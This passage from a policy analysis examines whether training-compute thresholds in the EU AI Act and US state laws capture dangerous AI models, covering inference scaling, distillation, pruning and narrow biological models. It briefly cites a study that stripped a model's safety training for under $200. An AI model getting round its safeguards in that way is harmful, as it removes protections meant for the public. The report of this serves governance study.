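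These corrections probably would not remove the problem for the EU. The Commission counts compute used after pre-training, but DeepSeek's total would have to be more than 2.6 times the estimate to reach 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act targets models that match the most advanced ones, and V3.2-Exp at least came close on this index. The threshold did not capture it, although the Commission may still designate such a model. The model is also a miss under the American laws only if it could contribute to a catastrophe, which general test scores cannot determine.

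There is less evidence on the newest models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page for September 2026 gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are 15 to 19 points above Grok 4's score, but in July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing enough for an estimate, or made most of the progress by other means. Outsiders cannot tell whether the leading models of 2026 were trained with far more than 10^26 FLOP or close to that amount. The California authorities should be better able to tell, if companies comply with the law.

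### Signs that the filter is failing

Nobody has to report a dangerous model trained below the threshold, so a regulator can learn that the threshold is missing such models only by examining models below it.

The simplest way to check a threshold meant to identify frontier models is to count, each quarter, how many of the ten or twenty most capable models fall below it. One could be an exception, but several from different developers would mean the threshold no longer identifies the frontier. Another warning would be a leading company releasing a new flagship trained with less compute than its predecessor, even if both are above the threshold, because this would show that the company's gains are coming from something other than more training compute.

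To check for a fixed danger, a regulator has to test for the dangerous ability itself. It could record the lowest training compute of any model that passes a given test, such as completing a cyberattack on a practice network without help, and then apply the formula for the remaining time. If the record is 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25, the regulator has about two years at g = 3 and less than ten months at the median catch-up rate in MIRI's post. It would also have to test the strongest open-weight models below the threshold, which it can download and test without the developer's permission.

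The regulator should use test questions that developers have not seen, since a high score on a public benchmark may come from leaked answers. It should also record how much computation each model was allowed per question, or it will mistake the effect of longer reasoning for more efficient training. Public estimates of training compute are often too rough to show whether a particular model crosses a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Claude Opus 4, but it labels the figure speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. That range includes the American threshold, so only Anthropic knows whether the model exceeds it.

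## Ability gained from computation at the time of use

A developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it do more computation on each question, without changing its parameters. Extended reasoning, for example, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index score with no change in its training compute. A threshold based only on training compute does not account for such gains.

### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and agents

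A language model generates its reply one token at a time, with one forward pass per token. At two operations per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer.

The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each step becomes part of the model's input for the next, so the model can split a hard problem into easier ones and correct earlier mistakes. This helped little until developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to do it. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent "reasoning model" trained this way.

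A user can also ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000. Someone must still pick out the correct answer, which is easy when it is a program or proof that a computer can check, and hard when it is legal advice. More tries don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

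Agents run a model inside software called a scaffold, which gives it tools, stores its notes and often divides a task among many copies. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Computation at the time of use explains only part of such a result, so the paper separates this "inference gain" from the "systems gain" that comes from tools and scaffolds. Systems gains are often cheap, and people can freely copy a scaffold's design once they know it.

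A training count leaves out this computation because it covers only the work of making the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory rules, and found that none attaches a duty to inference. The threshold definitions in the three American state laws don't mention inference.

Adding inference to the law's total would barely change it. Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters took 10^24 FLOP to train, and a user gives it 10,000 times the usual computation on one hard question, which may produce a far better answer. That takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or two millionths of the training compute. The user would have to do this for 500,000 questions to equal the training run.

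*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), leaves inference out for a different reason. It treats inference as happening downstream, after the developer has finished. This fits open-weight models that other people run on their own chips, but many developers run their models themselves and charge more for longer reasoning.

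### Ord's argument about inference spent on users

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines what this means for thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay published by Forethought in February 2025. GovAI published a revised version that October. Ord starts from reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest practical gains, possibly because developers were short of high-quality text. He argues that if developers put their extra computation into inference, the consequences depend on whether they use it to answer users' requests or to produce training material within the company.

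For the case of users' requests, Ord needs an exchange rate between the two kinds of computation. Earlier research by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson at Epoch AI suggested that ten times more inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. The February essay turns this into a rule of thumb, which amounts to

effective training compute = training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

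Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that runs with 10,000 times more inference compute. Since 10,000^0.7 is about 630, its effective training compute is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 10^27 that Ord gives. The exponents in the research he relies on range from 0.5 to 1, which would put the result between 10^26 and 10^28. Across that range, a model trained well below the European threshold performs like one trained at or above the American threshold.

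This needn't be expensive if the user has only a few important tasks. Ord suggests that someone could scale up inference by a factor of 100,000 for these. For the example model with 100 billion parameters, that is 2 × 10^19 FLOP per answer, or about eleven hours on a single H100 at 50% utilisation.

Ord recognises that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which extra computation adds nothing, but he expects developers to keep raising that plateau. His evidence is that OpenAI's o3 model made use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The two models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inference.

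The revision kept this example but softened the conclusion. In February, Ord wrote that inference scaling would "derail the current paradigm" of compute thresholds, under the heading "Breaking the strategy". In October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) wrote that it could "potentially undermine" thresholds, under a heading beginning "Complicate". He added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models trained with a great deal of compute also benefit from inference and will probably still be the most capable.

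He also softened his claims about model weights. The February version argued that high inference costs make stolen or openly published weights less valuable, because whoever has them must still pay to run the model. The October version says "somewhat" less valuable, and warns that these costs do not protect against someone who wants only a few excellent answers, for instance about acquiring a biological weapon. More models would now be good enough for that person. This correction matters for the state laws because they define catastrophic risk by a single incident.

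### How far extra inference goes

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the most detailed test of Ord's argument against recent data. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote it on a fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team. That team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22, so it has a particular interest in whether inference offers a way around such limits. The paper gives his own views, which MIRI does not necessarily share.

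He combined test results from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), very difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and reasoning over long documents. He grouped the results by the number of tokens each model produced and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off for models from every half-year he examined. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

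On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Models trained with a tenth of the compute thus needed about 14 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, which does not match his token counts. Both figures fall within the range of 10 to 100 times that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated.

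Saving training compute this way takes less extra inference compute than the token counts suggest, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. According to the appendix to Ord's February essay, the standard recipe for using ten times as much training compute makes a model about three times as large. On that assumption, a model a third the size that generates 14 times as many tokens uses less than five times as much inference compute.

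Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the trade-off has limits and that training compute still bounds what a model can do, so thresholds remain useful. The plateaus in his curves are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because each point averages a different set of models, and the models that produced the most tokens were not always the best. A curve can therefore flatten even if each model would still gain from reasoning longer. He also notes that his data do not cover repeated sampling and filtering, the method most likely to help someone who needs only one success.

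His comparison of two OpenAI models avoids the first problem. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same date, and the larger took about nine times as much training compute (4.9 × 10^24 FLOP against 5.5 × 10^23). The larger model scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests, so extra inference may help a small model least on the difficult, lengthy tasks that worry regulators most. These estimates of gain per token come from only two reasoning settings per model and one pair of models.

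Goemans and colleagues give two examples in which a weaker model caught up with a stronger one. Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, using a technique that combines many reasoning attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Under Ord's rule of thumb, 2.5 times as much inference makes up for less than a twofold difference in training compute, so the DeepSeek result mainly suggests that the two models were already close on those tests. The Qwen result is a bigger problem for a training-compute threshold, because the difference in size is probably much greater.

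Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what inference can achieve, since most impressive demonstrations have used models at or near the frontier. They accept that this may be true of the most advanced abilities, but they worry that as ordinary models improve, more people can use them to reach dangerous results.

### A tenfold gain, worked through

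Researchers often express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement. Ruiloba Portilla cites a gain of about ten for a reasoning model over a non-reasoning model of similar scale on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and Mock AIME. He doesn't name the models, and the gain could be quite different for another pair.

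If the figure is right, a reasoning model trained on 10^25 FLOP would score on those tests like a non-reasoning model trained on 10^26. It would be at the European threshold but at a tenth of the American thresholds. Its compute count would include the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason, but this may not add much. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the training compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. At that share, learning to reason would raise the count by about a quarter but improve test scores as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

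The equivalence holds only for those tests. The same model might do no better than other models trained with 10^25 operations at writing, recalling obscure facts or judging situations where nobody can check the answer. A regulator that multiplied every reasoning model's compute by ten would therefore get false alarms in some fields and might still underestimate ability in others.

The gain also uses up the safety margin in a threshold. At g = 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers a dangerous ability that first appears at 10^26 for 2.1 years. If the ability first appeared in non-reasoning models, and reasoning is worth a factor of ten on it, reasoning models can reach it at 10^25 immediately, and the margin is zero. With G as the compute-equivalent gain on the dangerous task, the earlier formula for the remaining time becomes

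log(C0 / (G × T)) / log(g) years

The regulator avoids this surprise only if it measured C0, the lowest training compute at which the ability appears, on models that already used as much inference compute as they could.

### The inference gap

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi of Inria for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes three weaknesses in rules that focus on training. The first, "threshold decoupling", is that a developer can combine a training run below the threshold with heavy inference and match frontier models without the extra scrutiny that applies above it. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The example shows that the threshold missed a strong model, but not that inference was the reason. Since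 o1 also reasons at length, R1's lower training compute must owe something to more efficient training.

The other two weaknesses affect models that the law already covers. Safety tests run at a fixed inference budget go out of date when the developer or a customer later allows longer reasoning ("evaluation staleness"). Auditors cannot see the hidden reasoning of closed models, and the visible reasoning of other models does not always show how they reached their answers ("reasoning opacity").

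Caparelli Piochi proposes a reform for each:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model. Signed technical specifications and logs would let an auditor check the declaration.
- They would test for dangerous abilities at that maximum budget, as well as at lower ones.
- For high-risk uses, they would keep full records of the model's reasoning for auditors, and disclose training methods that make those records less faithful.

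Ord argues that regulators could add all three reforms to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models without waiting for new research. He says the Code already requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute, so the testing reform would make an existing duty more precise.

These reforms would improve the supervision of covered models, but they leave the first gap largely open, because a model below the threshold is exempt from the Code's heaviest duties unless the Commission designates it. Caparelli Piochi also acknowledges that developers can't control how much computation others use to run an open-weight model, so they could only disclose what it can do with different amounts.

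Agents make a declared budget per call less informative because, as Caparelli Piochi points out, one task can involve hundreds of calls. His example is a cybersecurity agent that passes a test in isolation and then, with tools, repeatedly searches for weaknesses and tries attacks. He adds that total inference can far exceed the compute used for training. That can be true of all users' inference combined, but hardly of a single task. With the 100-billion-parameter model, 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each take 10^19 FLOP, or a hundred-thousandth of a 10^24 training run. A regulator interested in agents would need the budget for the whole task, which often only the customer knows.

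### Inference spent inside training

Ord's other case has nearly the opposite effect on a threshold. The developer uses heavy inference to produce good answers, then trains a model on them so that it can give similar answers without the extra computation. The developer can repeat this with the improved model.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, is a clear example of ability gained from computation at the time of use. Its neural network took a board position and estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search program called the network thousands of times per move to explore possible continuations, which produced better moves than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winners of the games, then ran the search again with the improved network. Each round used 25,000 games that the system played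 against itself.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, its Elo rating was 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search during play, the final network's rating was 3,055. The system illustrates both of Ord's cases. Inference during training raised the network from random play to professional level, and inference during play added more than 2,000 points that a count of training compute would not reflect.

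Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero to explain what a count of training computation should include. They estimate that the search took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP for each move, while training on that move took 10^11. A count limited to the training step would include less than 0.2% of the computation. Under their proposal, computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The search counts under the second criterion because its positions came from the network's own play at that moment and would be much less useful for training a different model.

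They would not count the compute used to make reusable synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. Any developer can store and reuse such data, so they compare making it to preparing an ordinary data set. They also point to a practical difficulty, since a developer may generate ten or a hundred answers for every one it keeps. However, a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model before release. The Commission's guidelines follow the recital and resolve the practical difficulty by counting discarded samples too.

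The American state laws explicitly include reinforcement learning in the compute count. That should cover the model's practice attempts, since reinforcement learning requires them. The laws do not mention computation that a developer uses to generate training data before the original run starts.

| Computation | Proposal by Erben and colleagues | Commission guidelines | American state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
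| Self-play and practice attempts in reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts, on the natural reading |
| Generating reusable training data that stay private | Does not count | Counts, including discarded samples | Unclear |
| Answering users' requests | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

The unclear case could decide whether a model crosses 10^26 FLOP. The earlier hypothetical model has 300 billion parameters and a training run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose its developer used another model of the same size to write 5 trillion of the training tokens, and kept one sample in thirty. The other model would have generated 150 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The European rules would count this as well as the training run, for a total of about 1.2 × 10^26. A developer in California could argue that only the 2.7 × 10^25 counts and that the law therefore doesn't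 apply. The states could settle the question by adding a sentence to the definition.

How much developers rely on this cycle is uncertain. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, and that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it made Grok 4, though he thinks the model improved little as a result. He also says nobody had yet repeated AlphaGo Zero's success with a language model, where good answers are harder to recognise than a won game. Ruiloba Portilla finds only circumstantial evidence. For example, the cost of running a model through the Artificial Analysis index fell by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes training data cheaper to produce. Falling prices partly reflect cheaper chips, so the number of operations may not have fallen as fast.

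Even when the compute count works, outsiders may learn little from it about a model that a company keeps for itself. Ord reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only when a developer places a model on the EU market, which would let a company improve its internal models for some time without outside scrutiny. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo that finds the Act has only narrow exceptions for AI systems used internally. If Pistillo is right, the remaining problem is enforcement, because the Commission would have to learn that the model exists.

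### When the trigger misses

More inference, like better algorithms, does not necessarily undermine a frontier threshold if the leading developers use it too. The threshold begins to fail when the leaders' scores stop rising with more computation and models below the threshold catch up. Ruiloba Portilla found that more training compute still brings higher scores at every token budget, which suggests that this has not happened in general, though the DeepSeek and Qwen examples show it happening on particular tests.

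A threshold that aims to catch a fixed danger is more likely to miss models that gain ability at the time of use. Misses are most likely when the user can check each attempt easily and needs only a few successes, and when the model already succeeds occasionally. Finding exploitable software flaws meets these conditions well, because an attacker can run the attack and see whether it works. Producing a pathogen meets them less well, because testing a design requires laboratory work, although longer reasoning could still improve a model's advice. Ruiloba Portilla's data come from academic, programming and customer-service tests, so they don't measure how much inference adds to either skill.

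Ord suggests a two-part trigger that would cover any model above 10^26 FLOP, and any model above a lower number, such as 10^24, whose developer has trained it to benefit from heavy inference. By public estimates, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and gpt-oss-120b each took between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. All three are below both the European and the American thresholds, but a two-part trigger with a lower number of 10^24 would cover them. It would not cover gpt-oss-20b. Ord worries that such a rule would be more complex and less clear-cut than a single number. It would also cover far more models than a 10^26 threshold alone, because nearly every leading developer now trains its models to reason, so the lower number would in practice become the threshold.

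## Small models and models made from larger ones

Ord's two-part trigger could cover models trained with as little as 10^24 FLOP, but many small models would still fall below that level. Some get their ability from a larger model, some learn one narrow task from scratch, and some are modest in size but deal with a dangerous subject, especially biology. Lowering the threshold further would still miss many of them, because legal definitions and counting rules exclude them at any threshold.

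### How developers make a small model from a large one

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of a stronger model called the teacher. A developer who controls the teacher can also train the student on the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carries more information than the single token it chose. The student needs less compute to learn from the teacher's answers than from ordinary text because the answers are better worked out.

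In pruning, the developer deletes the parameters or layers of a large model that contribute least, then retrains the rest to recover lost performance. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) describes how Nvidia researchers cut a model with 15 billion parameters down to 8 billion and 4 billion, using up to 40 times fewer training tokens for each model than training from scratch would have taken. Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits, makes a model cheaper to run and adds almost nothing to the training-compute count.

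Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. The Allen Institute for AI did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to make Tülu 405B. One stage trained the model to prefer better-rated answers, which Erben and colleagues estimate took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model. The model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is small, but Erben and colleagues warn that techniques that use this little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, including ones that bear on systemic risk. Gade and colleagues also reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters for less than $200.

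Small models can make large gains on a single skill. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that went from 45% to 68% after further training on good synthetic data, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. They add that small models still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

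*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, concludes from techniques like these that models with identical capabilities may face different rules. It is right that the models' compute counts can differ, but whether their capabilities are identical depends on the case. DeepSeek's models are the best-documented case.

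### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applied to the active parameters alone, the formula based on model size gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

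A month later DeepSeek released R1, which starts from V3's weights and adds reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this added training took about 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. V3 had taken 2.79 million hours, so turning it into a reasoning model added about 5%, well below the 20% that Erben and colleagues took from an outside estimate. R1's total is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the Commission's indicator for ordinary general-purpose models but below every other threshold.

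Someone with only the chip records could reach a different answer. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which an H800 can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations per second, and the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. If the chips ran at 50% of that peak, as the Commission usually assumes, the chip hours for V3 and R1 together give 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. The formula based on model size implies that they ran at about 17%. The lower total from that formula is much more credible, but a regulator would need DeepSeek's logs to be sure.

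DeepSeek then used R1 as a teacher for six open models from Alibaba and Meta, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It trained them on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to the same starting model, without R1's answers, that model reached only 47%. Much of the student's ability therefore came from R1.

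The distillation added very little to the student's training compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, each pass through them took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) = 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/13,000 of the European threshold. Nearly all of the student's compute came from training its starting model, for which Alibaba used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The teacher model can belong to another company, which may not have consented. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek replied in the *Nature* review that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not collected them on purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

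Those are Anthropic's figures, and they do not establish how much the three companies' models gained, but they allow an estimate of the compute involved. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million answers contain 3.2 × 10^10 tokens. Training on those tokens takes about 7 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with as many active parameters as V3, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. Generating the answers might have taken Anthropic 6 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming for illustration that its model used a trillion parameters per token. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data would add that to the student model's count. The student's developer could not measure it, because the computation ran on someone else's chips, but including it would rarely change whether the model crosses the threshold.

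### The European rule for modified models

The European Commission's treatment of a derived model depends mainly on who made it. If the original developer distils, quantises or merges its model, the Commission regards the result as part of the same model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run. The duties attached to a systemic-risk model therefore also apply to its smaller versions.

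A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

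| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Modification above which the modifier takes on duties (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Unknown compute, systemic-risk model | Not disclosed | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Unknown compute, other general-purpose model | Not disclosed | 3.3 × 10^22 |

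If another firm had made R1 from V3, it would have used about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a sixth of the amount that would make it responsible. Tülu's preference training used about 1/26,000 of the compute needed to meet the criterion. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion today and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

It uses a fraction because training on a given data set takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large models more harshly. The fraction is fair to modifiers but is a poor guide to danger. Removing a model's safeguards, or training it on a few thousand examples from a hazardous field, can alter the risk at any size with almost no compute. The fraction also creates an odd incentive. A firm modifying Llama 3.1 405B may use 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP before it takes on any duties, while a firm modifying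 an equally large systemic-risk model whose training compute is undisclosed may use only a quarter as much.

If a firm modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original's training compute, the Commission presumes that the modified model also poses systemic risk, and the firm must notify the Commission and assess the risks afresh. If the original was not a systemic-risk model, the modified one can still exceed the threshold, because the Commission counts the compute used to train any weights that a developer builds on. For example, a firm might take an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and train it further with 3 × 10^24. The modification exceeds a third of the original's compute, and the combined 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the systemic-risk threshold.

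A distilled model does not inherit compute in this way, because the Commission excludes the teacher's training compute. Erben and colleagues give the practical reason, that nobody can reliably say how much of a teacher's training compute passes into the data it generates. They add that it is hard to audit a data set for synthetic text, let alone identify the model that generated it. These are good reasons not to add a teacher's 10^26 FLOP to a student's total, but they also explain why the total is such a poor guide to the student.

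Merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, poses the opposite problem. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would total 10^26 FLOP, although the merged model may be little better than the best of them. The Commission counts the compute of every component, whereas Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component when a developer assembles existing models into a single network. They admit that this lets a developer hide compute by joining many slightly smaller models.

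### The American rules and New York's deleted clause

Cooley points out that California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws count the compute used in later training as well as in the original run, so fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could push a model over 10^26 FLOP even if pre-training stayed below it.

Read literally, this would also make a frontier model of any open 10^26 model that a start-up had briefly adjusted, since the total includes the original run. But the start-up would have no duties, however much it changed the model's behavior, because it would not count as a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the start-up has not used that much itself. California's definition works the same way.

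New York's legislature had tried to close part of this gap. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation", if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The definition included training on the larger model's output alone, so a model could be covered even if its developer did not have the larger model's weights.

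The clause was narrower than it sounds. At DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip hours, nearly enough for V3's entire training run. R1's reinforcement learning cost about 6% of that $5 million, and the small models distilled from it should have cost far less. According to Cooley, the law's duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The clause would mainly have applied when a leading company spent heavily on distilling its own flagship into a cheaper product. It would not have covered a newcomer that copied the flagship through a paid account.

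Lawmakers removed the distillation clause in the amendments of March 2026. Governor Hochul's approval memorandum gave only a general reason, that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, a law-journal article by Berman and Oberfield (2025), quotes her describing the changes as "certain clarifications". MultiState reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and that its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise. The clause appears to have been removed because California had nothing like it, not because anyone had shown that it would work badly.

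### When the parent was covered

Whether a derived model escapes depends on who made it and on how.

| How the model was made from a covered parent | EU | American state laws |
|---|---|---|
| The same developer fine-tunes or prunes the parent | Covered as the same model | Covered, since the original run counts |
| The same developer distils it into a new student | Probably covered as the same model | Not covered unless the student's own count exceeds 10^26 |
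| Another firm fine-tunes or prunes its open weights | The firm has duties only above a third of the parent's compute | The firm has duties only if it used more than 10^26 itself |
| Another firm distils it from its answers | Not covered unless the student's own count exceeds 10^25 or it matches the best models | Not covered unless the student's own count exceeds 10^26 |

The Commission's guidelines leave it unclear whether a student model counts as a separate model from its teacher. They list distillation among the steps in a single model's life, but they date that life from a large pre-training run, and a student may have its own. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, written for the law firm Fenwick while California was still debating SB 1047, Zach Harned describes how a company might try to avoid the threshold by training a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, never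 offering it in Europe, and selling a student trained with less. Harned doubts that this would succeed, because Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act also covers models whose tested capabilities match those of the most advanced models, regardless of compute. The Commission might also argue that the teacher is itself on the European market, since it treats a model as on the market if the model is used internally for processes essential to a product sold to others.

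The American laws have no comparable route. A student of a covered model is not a frontier model, even if it could help someone cause the harm that the statutes describe, and even if the same developer made the teacher. The teacher's developer keeps its duties for the teacher. For an open-weight model, these should include considering what others will do with it, because the New York State Senate's text defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". But the definition of catastrophic risk requires an incident involving a frontier model, and a distilled copy does not qualify. The laws also give no duties for the copy to the person who made it, who knows best what it can do.

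### Narrow models trained from scratch

A model can also be small because its task is narrow. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, presents the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth of V3's total. The model solves puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI tests. In an ARC-AGI test, the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

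The model keeps a draft answer and a block of numbers that serves as working notes. A two-layer network first updates the notes several times, using the question and the current draft, and then uses the notes to revise the draft. The model repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Reusing one small network this way does work that would otherwise need a much deeper one.

Training the model for ARC-AGI takes about three days on four H100 chips and costs less than $500. At 50% utilisation, that is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/200 of the Commission's 10^23 indicator and 1/20,000 of the systemic-risk threshold. The paper reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, measured 40% and 6% on hidden puzzles. Several much larger general models of the time scored lower.

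General models have since scored far higher. In early 2026 ARC Prize verified scores of 98% and 77% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also cost less to run, at $0.52 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle against $1.76 for the Tiny Recursive Model.

The result is very weak evidence of general ability. The Tiny Recursive Model cannot read, write or program. It was trained on the worked examples from the same puzzles it was tested on, repeated many times in rotated and recoloured forms, so it needs new training before it can attempt a new puzzle. But the result does show that on a task with clear rules and a checkable answer, a well-chosen design can reduce the compute needed by many orders of magnitude.

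If any narrow task of this kind is dangerous, changing the compute threshold would not help. A model like this would not be a "foundation model" under the state laws, whose definition requires a broad data set and general output, and the Commission likewise excludes models that do only one thing well. Both definitions make sense for puzzle solvers but become a problem when the narrow subject is biology.

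### Biological and chemical models

Neither the EU nor the three states have an equivalent of the 10^23 threshold that the revoked Executive Order 14110 set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Some recent biological models used more training compute than that threshold, and others used less.

| Model | Subject | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
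| AlphaFold | Protein structures | 10^20 | A thousandth |
| Evo 1 (2024) | DNA of microbes and the viruses that infect them | 1.3 × 10^22 | An eighth |
| xTrimoPGLM | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| ESM3 (2024) | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times |
| Evo 2 (2025) | DNA from all forms of life | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times |

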